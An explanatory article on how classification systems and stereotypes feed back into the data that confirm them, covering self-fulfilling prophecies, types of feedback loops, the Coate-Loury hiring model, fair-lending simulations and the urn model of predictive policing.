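# Feedback loops between stereotypes and data in classification systems

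## What a self-reinforcing category is

A self-reinforcing category is a classification whose use produces outcomes that people or software then record as support for it. The classification may be a clerk's stereotype about a nationality, an entry on a list of risky districts, or a score from a statistical model. It reinforces itself through a feedback loop, in which a decision affects the data or the people that later decisions depend on. Researchers have looked for such loops in policing, lending, hiring, welfare and border control.

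Factory inspection offers a simple case. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a company that counts mistakes at several sites and monitors one of them more strictly than the rest. Suppose that there are two sites, that workers at both make a mistake in 5 percent of their tasks, and that the inspectors have time for 400 checks a month. The loop then runs like this:

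1. The manager marks the northern site as careless, on no evidence.
2. Inspectors make 300 checks in the north and 100 in the south.
3. They record 15 mistakes in the north and 5 in the south.
4. The manager compares the totals, finds three times as many mistakes in the north, and marks the site as careless again.

All 15 northern mistakes really happened, but the manager wrongly treats a count that depends on the number of checks as a measure of the workers' accuracy. Campaigners described a similar loop in a British visa-sorting tool.

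### Changing the people or changing the record

The idea is older than machine learning. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton used the title phrase for "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that their bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make the bank fail.

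Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and the unionists then pointed to the strikebreaking as proof. Merton called this "a reign of error" because the believer can cite real events. He argued that the exclusion came first, noting that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. This evidence is suggestive, but Merton gave no figures, and much else about American industry changed in those decades.

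Exclusion pushed Black workers into the strikebreaking they were stereotyped for, whereas the northern factory workers are exactly as careful at the end as they were at the start, and only the record has changed. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reserves Merton's term for cases where reality comes to match the belief, so the factory case would not qualify. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the result for proof that the belief was true all along. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this is a convention, so their case would not qualify either.

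How to correct a category depends on which of these has happened. Better counting would clear the northern site, but it would not have cleared the Black workers, because an accurate count of strikebreakers would have matched what the unionists believed.

### Where a decision can feed back

A feedback loop can close at several points in an automated system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision as a pipeline, as in this example of a loan. A person who joins the pool of applicants has a real ability to repay, θ, which the lender cannot observe. The lender does observe some features, x, such as a credit score. A model f turns them into a prediction, ŷ = f(x), and the lender grants the loan if ŷ is above a threshold. The borrower later repays or defaults, which is the outcome, y. The lender can then add the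 pair (x, y) to the data used to fit the next version of the model.

Both x and y are proxies, quantities that someone records in place of the one that matters. The standard example is arrests. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explain that nobody can measure who committed a crime, so the makers of criminal risk scores use arrests instead, and the data then partly reflect how police behave. Confusingly, "proxy" also means a seemingly neutral fact that correlates with membership of a protected group. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about a firm, Evolv, which found that the distance between home and workplace predicted which employees would quit. Evolv dropped the measure because segregated housing links distance to race. Feedback loops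 depend mostly on the first kind of proxy, because police can make more arrests in a district even when people there are not committing more crimes.

Pagan and colleagues distinguish five loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision affects.

A *sampling* loop changes who is represented in the data. Speech recognisers have made more mistakes with non-native speakers than with native ones. People stop using a product that keeps misrecognising their speech, and the company then retrains it on recordings in which their accents are even rarer.

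An *individual* loop changes the person's real traits. One example comes from Merton's remarks on schooling. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, and a politician from the state then cited the small number of Black physicians as proof that Black people were inferior.

In a *feature* loop, the decision changes the measurements instead. A borrower who repays a loan gains a better credit score. If lenders turn away recent immigrants because they have no local credit history, that history stays empty, even if those applicants would have repaid reliably. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that feature loops and individual loops can be hard to tell apart. For example, a student who takes a course for an admissions test may learn more or may only get a higher score.

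An *outcome* loop changes what happens to the person before anyone records the result. American courts release some defendants before trial and detain others, many of whom cannot afford bail. Courts assign cases to stricter and more lenient judges almost at random. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe studies that used this to isolate the effect of detention and found that it made a conviction more likely. If a court classed poor defendants as high risk, detained them, and then checked the classification against convictions, the classification would look more accurate partly because of the detentions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar loop in lending, where a bank charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher interest rate and the extra cost brings on the default.

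The last type, the *model* loop, depends on retraining, which means refitting a model to data gathered since it went into use. The loop exists when the system's decisions determine which cases enter those data. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. In the bail example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), detention hides the outcomes that a risk score is meant to predict, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.

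Retraining on selective labels can go wrong even in a simple case. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which the model accepts only people with one feature value, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Each new fit to the accepted cases then pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because cases that might have supported a lower value never enter the data.

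Hiring is a more realistic example. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used past applications to a large American company to compare three ways of choosing whom to interview. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of the people the company's recruiters picked. A conventional model, which the researchers kept updating with the results of its own picks, lowered the share to 4.2 percent. A model that favoured the applicants it was most uncertain about raised it to 24.3 percent, with little loss in quality. The researchers estimated that the company would eventually hire 27 percent of this model's picks, compared with 32 percent of the conventional model's and 10 percent of the recruiters'. These results are reconstructed from old files, and hiring results existed only for applicants the recruiters had interviewed. The drop from 9.4 to 4.2 percent also does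 not show that updating made the conventional model worse with each round, because the comparison is with human recruiters and not with an earlier version of the model.

Selective labels also distort fairness checks. One common test, equality of opportunity, compares the share of people in each group who get a loan, among those who would repay it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if a lender runs this test on its existing borrowers, the gap between groups is always zero. Everyone in that sample has a loan, so the share is 100 percent in every group, however the lender treated other applicants.

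Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions does not fully solve the problem. If the quantity of interest is the gap in ability to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average error of the predictions about those rejected people. Say the lender rejects 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, and the predictions understate repayment among the rejected by 10 percentage points in both. Group 1 then looks 6 points worse than it is and group 0 only 2 points worse. The predictions are equally wrong about both groups, and still the group that the lender rejects more often comes out 4 points further behind.

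One system can contain several loops, and a lending system can contain all five types listed by Pagan and colleagues. A lending decision can affect a person's finances, credit score and chance of default, the data for the next model, and the mix of people who apply next time. Pagan and colleagues checked their list against 24 papers and claim only that it covers the examples they found there. Fybish and Susnjak adopted the same five types in their review.

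### Bias, persistence and amplification

A classification system can be biased without a feedback loop. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will repeat them. If the employer never updates the model, it stays biased, but its own decisions contribute nothing to that bias. Pagan and colleagues note that even regular retraining creates no model loop if cases enter the data regardless of what the system decided about them.

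Where a loop does exist, it may preserve a disparity, enlarge it or remove it, and the factory shows how much depends on the rule that turns records into decisions. If the manager divides next month's 400 checks in proportion to recorded mistakes, 15 to 5, the north gets 300 checks again and the false difference persists at the same size. If the manager instead shifts another 50 checks each month to the site with more recorded mistakes, the north gets 350 and then all 400, and no news of any kind arrives from the south. That is amplification. And if the manager divides mistakes by checks, both sites come out at 5 percent and the stereotype has nothing left to stand on. (These sums leave out chance, which the urn model of predictive policing puts back in.)

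Simulations show the same variety. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, in two groups, and a single item to recommend. In one version, users who received no recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. Pagan and colleagues hesitate to say that this group suffered from an amplified bias, because the two groups began almost equal in number and the loop's rules created the imbalance. In another version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommendations produced accurate new information about what users liked, and the error fell to about zero.

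Groups can drift apart even when they start out equal in every respect. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that loses users when it serves them badly. For each group k,

users next round = λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where λₖ is the present number of users, Rₖ their average loss (how badly the service does for them), ν(Rₖ) the fraction who stay at that loss, and bₖ the number of newcomers. In their simulation two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations left one slightly smaller, the next model fitted it slightly worse, and after 500 rounds it had almost vanished from the data.

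A simpler case from Hashimoto and colleagues shows the mechanism. Half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, the service gives everybody the average, and each user's loss is the squared distance from what they wanted. With equal numbers, the answer is 0 and everyone loses 1. If there are instead 600 users on the plus side and 400 on the minus side, the answer moves to 0.2, so each user in the larger group loses 0.64 and each user in the smaller group loses 1.44. If the fraction who stay is e raised to the power of minus the loss, 53 percent of the larger group return but only 24 percent of the smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal split is unstable here, meaning that any small departure from it grows. They assume the rule for leaving, and only data about real users could show how readily they give up on a bad service.

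A single measurement cannot separate these cases. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a test on a fixed data set can find bias, but only repeated rounds, live or simulated, can show whether a loop is making the bias grow.

### What has to be shown

Biggs proposes a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. The factory example passes, because the south would have had the longer list of mistakes if the manager had picked on it. Merton's schooling example may not pass. Biggs suspects that the belief in Black inferiority was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, white officials who gave up the belief might still have underfunded Black schools, and the belief would not have caused the harm to the pupils, though the harm would be just as real. The test also avoids hard questions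 about whether the belief was originally true. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, nobody can say whether it was "really" peaceful beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed had the police held off.

For a data system, the test is whether three links hold. The category has to change the decision, so that the same person would get different treatment under a different label. The decision has to change the people or what someone records about them. The changed people or records then have to influence a later decision, whether through retraining, a revised watch list or an official who reads the monthly totals. Evidence of one link is often mistaken for evidence of the whole loop. The bail studies provide strong evidence that detention raises convictions, the middle link, but they do not show that any court uses those convictions to set later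 risk scores.

To show amplification, an investigator must also measure the same disparity in the same way over several rounds. Even then, a widening gap may have an outside cause. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. To attribute the widening to the loop, an investigator needs some estimate of how the gap would have changed without it.

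## Theory: how a stereotype can change the people it describes

The Black workers in Merton's example changed because white unionists controlled where they could work. People can also change in response to the label itself, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect" in *Kinds of People* (2006). Doctors, social scientists and officials study kinds of people to help, control or change them. Hacking argued that such people are "moving targets" because being studied changes them, so they are no longer quite the same kind of people as before.

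One of Hacking's cases was multiple personality, a psychiatric diagnosis for patients who seem to have several distinct selves. In a passage that Tsou (2007) quotes, Hacking observed that some doctors in the 1840s had such patients but pictured the disorder very differently from doctors in the 1990s. Patients tend to behave as doctors and other authority figures expect. This creates a feedback loop when doctors see patients whose symptoms have changed and revise their description of the disorder, which then shapes what they expect of the next patients.

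In this case the category changes along with the people, so a looping effect can make a description obsolete as easily as it can confirm it. Tsou (2025) argues against Hacking that classified kinds with a biological basis stay stable despite the feedback and still support reliable predictions. Hacking's account is mostly historical and descriptive, and it gives no general rule for when a category will confirm itself. Economists have worked out such rules for hiring, using much stronger assumptions.

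### Two origins of statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination means judging a person by the presumed average of their group, or by the poorer information available about that group. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) trace the idea to the economists Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), who explained it differently.

Phelps assumed that employers' measures of productivity are noisier for minority workers. Suppose two groups both average 60 in ability, and one applicant from each scores 80 on a test. If the test is reliable for the first group, an employer might put a weight of 0.8 on the score and 0.2 on the group average, and so estimate the applicant's ability at 76. If the test is noisier for the second group, the employer might weight the two equally and estimate only 70. (An applicant who scored 40 would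 get a higher estimate with the noisier test.) Both estimates are reasonable given the quality of the test, and nobody's ability has changed.

Arrow showed that discrimination can arise without any such difference between the groups. Workers decide how much to invest in their skills based on how they expect employers to treat them, so a prejudiced belief can produce the evidence that supports it. In Arrow's model, the minority ends up with lower wages for the same work. Coate and Loury kept wages equal, since unequal pay for the same job is illegal and fairly easy to detect, and looked instead at who gets the better jobs.

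### The Coate and Loury model

Workers belong to group B or group W, and the two groups are identical apart from the label. Events then run in this order:

1. Each worker decides whether to pay a cost, c, for training, which could mean studying hard at school or acquiring good work habits. The cost varies from person to person, with the same spread in both groups.
2. An employer sees the worker's group and a noisy signal, θ, such as a test result. Trained workers tend to get higher signals.
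3. The employer gives the worker a good job if θ reaches the standard, s, that the employer has set for that group. Everyone else gets a basic job.
4. A good job is worth ω to the worker. The employer gains xₜ if the worker has trained and loses xᵤ if not.

Let π be the share of a group that the employer believes to have trained, and φ(θ) the likelihood of signal θ from an untrained worker divided by its likelihood from a trained one. The employer does best to offer the good job whenever

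xₜ/xᵤ ≥ [(1 − π)/π] · φ(θ).

A lower π makes the right-hand side larger, so workers from a group with a bad reputation need a better signal. A worker, for their part, trains if

c ≤ ω · [Fᵤ(s) − Fₜ(s)],

where Fᵤ(s) and Fₜ(s) are the chances that an untrained and a trained worker fall short of the standard. The bracket measures how much training improves the chance of a good job. It is small when the standard is so high that hardly anyone meets it, and also when it is so low that nearly everyone does.

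The model is in equilibrium when the share of each group that trains equals the share that employers believe has trained. Coate and Loury prove that, if the rewards are large enough, several different beliefs about the same group can be self-confirming. Employers can then hold one of these beliefs about group W and another about group B.

Their simplest version uses a test that only trained workers can pass and only untrained workers can fail, though either can get an unclear result. In this illustration, trained workers pass 40 percent of the time, untrained workers fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. A good job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. An employer gains $10,000 by giving a good job to a trained worker and loses $30,000 by giving one to an untrained worker, so the employer needs to be at least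 75 percent sure that a worker is trained.

Suppose employers believe that 80 percent of W workers and 40 percent of B workers have trained. Among 100 W workers, they then expect 52 unclear results, 48 of them (92 percent) from trained workers. Among 100 B workers, they expect 36 unclear results, 24 of them (67 percent) from trained workers. So employers accept an unclear result from a W worker but not from a B worker.

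| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe has trained | 80% | 40% |
| Job after an unclear result | good | basic |
| Chance of a good job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a good job without training | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth to a worker | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share that trains | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs prove correct, but if employers had started with the opposite beliefs, B would have been the better-trained group. Small errors in employers' beliefs do not change the outcome. As long as employers believe that fewer than half of B workers have trained, they keep the strict standard, 40 percent of B workers train, and the belief returns to 40 percent.

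The stereotype also costs employers money, since they earn an average of $6,800 from each W worker and $1,600 from each B worker. But no single employer can end it. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one lenient firm barely changes the value of training.

### What a hiring quota does

Coate and Loury study a crude rule that requires employers to place the same share of each group in good jobs. They set aside the more obvious remedy, requiring employers to apply the same standard to both groups, because a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw. In the example, employers place 84 percent of W workers and 16 percent of B workers in good jobs, so they must raise the B share or lower the W share to comply.

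If B workers are 10 percent of the workforce, there are nine W workers for every B worker. Turning away a W worker with an unclear result costs an employer about $6,900 on average, and knowingly promoting an untrained B worker costs $30,000. Closing the gap by turning away W workers takes nine times as many decisions as closing it by promoting B workers, so it costs about $62,000 for every $30,000 spent on promotions. Employers therefore treat W workers as before. They give good jobs to all B workers who pass or get an unclear result, and to two-thirds of those who fail.

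An untrained B worker now has a 73 percent chance of a good job. Training is worth only about $2,700, so 27 percent of the group trains. Employers then have to promote even more of those who fail to meet the standard in order to fill the quota, and training falls towards 20 percent, half its earlier level. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. B workers get good jobs at the same rate as W workers, but employers have better grounds for their low opinion than before the quota. If the government withdrew the quota, employers would go back to the strict standard and training would recover only to 40 percent.

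With other payoffs, the same quota can equalize training rates. Suppose a good job is worth $6,000 to a worker, and a bad placement costs the employer only twice what a good one earns. Before the quota, 48 percent of W workers and 24 percent of B workers train. If B workers make up less than about 9 percent of the workforce, employers again comply by promoting some who fail, but this time they initially promote fewer than a third of those who fail. B workers now gain more from training than they did under the strict standard, and their training rate gradually rises to 48 percent. The government can then remove the quota without changing the outcome.

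The difference arises because a higher standard shuts some workers out of good jobs but may also induce more workers to train. If the first effect always outweighs the second, the share of a group in good jobs falls whenever its standard rises. Equal shares then require equal standards, which lead to equal training, so the quota is certain to remove the stereotype. Coate and Loury suggest as a rough guide that this happens when the test reveals little about training, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. The average worker's training costs $5,000 in both examples, but it returns up to $8,000 in the first and at most $4,800 in the second.

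When the condition fails, a patronising equilibrium can arise if the payoffs fall in a certain range and the disadvantaged group is a small enough minority. They also warn that a quota can equalise beliefs by lowering employers' opinion of W workers, which may leave both groups worse off.

Coate and Loury prefer to pay the workers. In the first example, a bonus of just over $2,500 for every B worker who gets a good job would lead more than half the group to train, even under the strict standard. Employers would then relax the standard, and the government could phase out the bonus. Paying employers to promote B workers is riskier, because it lowers the standard and can weaken the incentive to train, as the quota did. If employers distrust a group so much that they give none of its members a good job, no bonus will help, because nobody expects to collect it. Coate and Loury think that only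 a quota could help in that case.

*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) easily reproduced the case in which a quota removes the stereotype. Where the theory predicted the patronising equilibrium, however, participants invested more than it predicted. Carlin and colleagues attributed this to a "certainty effect", the tendency to overvalue a sure thing, because a trained worker in the patronising equilibrium is sure of a good job. The result is a reason to doubt that the patronising equilibrium would occur, though a laboratory session is a poor substitute for years of schooling. A study of French supermarkets found that biased managers affected minority cashiers' performance, but it dealt with effort on the job, not training.

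### Lending rules and later credit scores

Lending decisions also change the credit scores that lenders later rely on. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's scores when the lender has to follow a fairness rule. They calculate the change in the group's average score as

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x),

where π(x) is now the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(x) the average change in score among those who get one.

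In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 150. Borrowers with a 75 percent chance of repaying therefore gain about 19 points on average, while those with a 60 percent chance lose 15. Borrowers break even at about 67 percent. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80 percent. As a fairness rule pushes the lender to approve more of the group, it first lends to people between 67 and 80 percent, whose scores rise on average, and then to people below 67 percent, whose scores fall on average.

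Liu and colleagues compare demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across the two groups, with equality of opportunity, which requires them only among people who would repay. They prove that either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A lender that only maximises profit cannot lower it, provided its own line is the stricter one, as in the simulation. Equality of opportunity can even lead a lender to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This happens if the profit-seeking lender would approve a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other.

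The simulation used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Black and white borrowers. Demographic parity led the lender just described to make so many loans that the average score of Black borrowers fell, while equality of opportunity did not lower it. When a default cost the lender ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered the average. A drop in the group's scores would look like evidence that its members had always been bad risks, even though the lending rule had helped cause it.

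The result weakens if the lender was already prejudiced. Liu and colleagues show that a lender who underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group, so extra loans are more likely to go to people who benefit. They model a single round of lending and assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75-point gain and the 150-point penalty, and different values would change which loans help borrowers and which harm them.

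Later work extended the model to repeated lending. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulator in which people who see their group refused become less likely to apply. A lender trained to satisfy equality of opportunity met the target early and then behaved much like one trained only to maximise profit. Between 15 and 26 percent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender penalised for the gap in wealth between the groups closed the gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. But in the simulator a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so generous lending cannot do the damage that Liu and colleagues warned of. This assumption favours the second lender. Palit and colleagues used simulation because the standard credit data sets are snapshots taken under one fixed approval rule, and cannot be used to learn how applicants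 would respond to another.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer lending rule also ends up cheaper for the lender. They found that a rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering any group's approval rate can do so if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point become better prospects after a loan than after a refusal. If the rule also lowers approvals in the better-off group, the lender's gains on one group have to outweigh its losses on the other. On credit-score data, some lenders that gave fairness only a little weight would have done better by giving it more, without reducing fairness.

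### Training for a rule that keeps changing

Coate and Loury assume that a given test result means the same thing in both groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. As in Coate and Loury's model, people train if the expected reward exceeds the cost. The institution applies one rule to everybody, which can use any number of features, and refits it each round to the current applicants.

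An article from Microsoft Research illustrates this with university admissions. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other, and the university starts with a cutoff of 1400. Some qualified students in the first group score below the cutoff, so fewer of that group's next cohort prepare. The university then finds fewer good candidates in that range and raises the cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

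A version of the model with round numbers shows that the loop can also run the other way. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Trained people score above 50 in group 1 and above 75 in group 2, and untrained people score below those cutoffs. The groups are the same size, and in both, a place is worth $5,000 and training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. The institution gains as much from a trained entrant as it loses from an untrained one.

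With a cutoff of 75, the institution turns away half of the trained people in group 1. Training is worth $2,500 to members of group 1 and $5,000 to members of group 2, so 25 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 2 train. With a cutoff of 50, half of group 1 trains, but a third of the untrained people in group 2 get in, so only 33 percent of that group trains. Both cutoffs are stable, because each is the institution's best choice given who has trained. A cutoff of 60 would lead 40 percent of each group to train, but any small disturbance would move the institution to 50 or 75. Nobody in this example holds a belief about either group, and the rule ignores group membership.

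Separate cutoffs would solve the problem here, because each group has a cutoff that sorts its members perfectly, and half of each group would then train. In real data, the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap, so even with separate rules a group's low training rate can confirm itself, as it can for Coate and Loury's workers. In simulations with the 2003 credit scores, separate rules raised the final qualification rate of white and Asian borrowers and lowered that of Black and Hispanic borrowers, each by less than 3 percentage points. With other assumptions about training costs, the effects were large and depended on how many people were qualified at the start.

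Subsidising training did better. Liu and colleagues prove that a subsidy creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even when scores overlap, but they do not prove that the population will reach it. In one simulation, a very large subsidy set off a cycle that left the average qualification rate lower than a moderate subsidy did.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the institution knows things it would not know in practice, including how many qualified people it wrongly rejects, which selective labels would hide. They also assume that people control whether they qualify, though a recession can make a sound business default on a loan. The finding that chance starting conditions can determine long-run outcomes does not depend on this set-up. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, reached a similar result with a firm that judges applicants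 better if it has recently hired from their group.

### Is an accurate belief a stereotype?

An employer in the first hiring example could object to the word "stereotype". The employer correctly believes that 40 percent of B workers have trained. Using a correct figure looks like good statistics, and more data would not change the figure.

Coate and Loury grant that the employers in their model hold correct beliefs and act rationally on them. But they argue that group membership is informative only because employers expect it to be, and that it is a mistake to blame the gap on an inherent limitation of group B. An employer who relies on the fact that fewer B workers have trained may easily come to believe, wrongly, that fewer would have trained however employers treated them.

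Employers cannot tell from hiring records which of the two claims is true. In a second hypothetical world, 60 percent of B workers live too far from any college for training to be worth its price, while the rest can train for less than $4,000. As in the first world, employers would find that 40 percent had trained, would set the strict standard, and would place 16 percent in good jobs. The difference would appear only if the standard changed. If all employers became lenient, the share who train would double to 80 percent in the first world but stay at 40 percent in the second. A brief trial by one firm would not reveal this, since it would not change what training is worth. However, Coate and Loury suggest that a firm whose workers acquire most of their skills after joining could test its beliefs by trying different promotion standards.

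A classifier's accuracy can even improve because people are doing worse. Valdrighi and colleagues found that when a lender measures its losses by its wrong predictions, its results may improve after deployment because applicants have become less able to repay. Someone almost certain to default is easy to classify correctly.

None of this shows that any actual gap between groups arose from employers' beliefs. Coate and Loury assumed identical groups to prove that a belief alone could produce a gap. Real groups often differ in schooling and wealth before they meet an employer, and some employers refuse to promote people they know to be capable. Coate and Loury also assume that all employers hold the same belief. In a real market, a firm with a better opinion of B workers might profit by hiring those its rivals overlook, and they leave open whether such competition would gradually eliminate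 the stereotype.

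## Theory: how a decision system can confirm its own records

A belief can also confirm itself without changing anyone's behaviour, if officials use it to decide where to look. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described one example, the "ratchet effect", in *Against Prediction* (2007). Suppose that a minority makes up 20 percent of drivers, and that 12 percent of minority drivers carry drugs, compared with 10 percent of other drivers. Minority drivers are then 23 percent of those who carry drugs. If police start by searching everyone at the same rate, 23 percent of the people they catch will belong to the minority. If they then devote 23 percent of their searches to the minority, its share of those caught rises to 26 percent, and if they keep adjusting in this way, it reaches 61 percent in the tenth round. By then criminal records are a poor guide to who offends, even though the police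 have recorded every search correctly and no driver's behaviour has changed.

### The urn model

Lum and Isaac's simulation of drug policing in Oakland (2016) pointed to a similar problem in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, set out to prove why it happens. They imagine one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for every recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day goes like this:

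1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the area that matches its colour.
2. The officer finds an incident there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

An area with 70 percent of the balls therefore gets 70 percent of the visits, on average. At first, the balls represent only discovered incidents, which officers find on visits the system assigns. Reported incidents, which come from the public, are added to the model later. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at exactly the true rate, so any distortion must come from the loop and not from prejudice about whom to stop. They want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

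Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The patrols should then split evenly, but nothing in the process pushes them towards that split. Area A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one area will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

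Early luck matters because it changes where the officer goes next. If the first discovery is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance that the officer visits A next rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more discovery moves that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares settle at a level that depends on what happened in the first few weeks. An officer who tossed a coin to choose between the areas would eventually learn that their crime rates were equal.

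The same result applies to the factory example when chance is included. Inspectors had recorded 15 mistakes in the north and 5 in the south. An urn that starts with those counts gives the north 75 percent of the checks on average, so the false difference persists but does not tend to grow. In 95 percent of single runs, the north ends up with between 54 and 91 percent of the checks.

Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance. If x is A's share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

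0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)].

When the urn is evenly split, A's share of new balls is 47.6 percent, which is also its correct share of the patrols (10/21). But the urn's mix determines where the officer goes, so A gets fewer visits as its share of the urn falls. When that share reaches 47.6 percent, only 45.2 percent of new balls belong to A. A's share of the new balls is always smaller than its share of the urn, so the decline stops only when A's share reaches zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, so every patrol eventually goes to B even though the crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

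"Eventually" can be a very long time. Ignoring chance, B's count has to grow about 86-fold before A's share falls from 50 to 40 percent. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, that would require about 1,400 more discoveries and take the lone officer over 35 years. With rates this close, early luck would matter far more within any realistic period than the true difference in crime.

The process speeds up if the system discards old records, as predictive policing software often does by training only on recent months. Ensign and colleagues modelled this by giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. The urn then stays small, so new discoveries keep their influence. They simulated this for 1,000 days with estimates of drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods, where the true difference was also larger. The neighbourhood with more drug crime should have received 56.7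 percent of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

### Adding reports from the public

Police also hear about crime from people who call them, and residents can call from an area that no officer visits. Let w be the weight that the system gives to reported incidents and 1 − w the weight of discovered ones, and let a and b be the crime rates in the two areas. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports, too, arrive in proportion to true crime. On an average day, reports add wa to A's count wherever the officer happens to be, while discoveries add (1 − w)ax, which depends on how often the officer goes there. A's share settles where it equals A's share of everything added:

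x = [wa + (1 − w)ax] / {w(a + b) + (1 − w)[ax + b(1 − x)]}.

The solution is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √{[(1 + κ)/2]² − λκ},

where λ = a/(a + b) is A's correct share and κ = w(a + b)/[(1 − w)(b − a)] compares the reports with the gap in discoveries. With rates of 10 and 11 percent and equal weights, κ is 21 and λκ is 10. A's share is therefore 11 − √111, or 46.4 percent, only slightly below the correct 47.6 percent. The results for other weights are:

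| Weight of reported incidents | Area A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a small flow of reports prevents a complete runaway, because A's count never stops growing. A modest flow nearly removes the distortion when the areas are this similar, but equal weights work less well when the areas differ more. If the rates are 10 and 20 percent, A should get 33 percent of the patrols but gets 27. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is awkward for predictive policing, since a forecast is most useful where crime rates actually differ.

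The reassuring half of the table depends on the assumption about reports. Residents who distrust the police may not call, and some crimes, such as drug dealing, give nobody an obvious reason to report them. If people in A report half as much crime as people in B for the same amount of offending, relying more on reports would replace one distortion with another.

### Correcting for the number of patrols

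Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts incidents from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times, and finds 90 incidents in A and 11 in B. The system ignores each record from A with a probability of 90 percent and each record from B with a probability of 10 percent. On average that leaves 9 records from A and 9.9 from B, which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. A system can get the same ratio without discarding data by dividing each count by the area's share of visits, which gives 100 for A and 110 for B. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s to correct for samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others.

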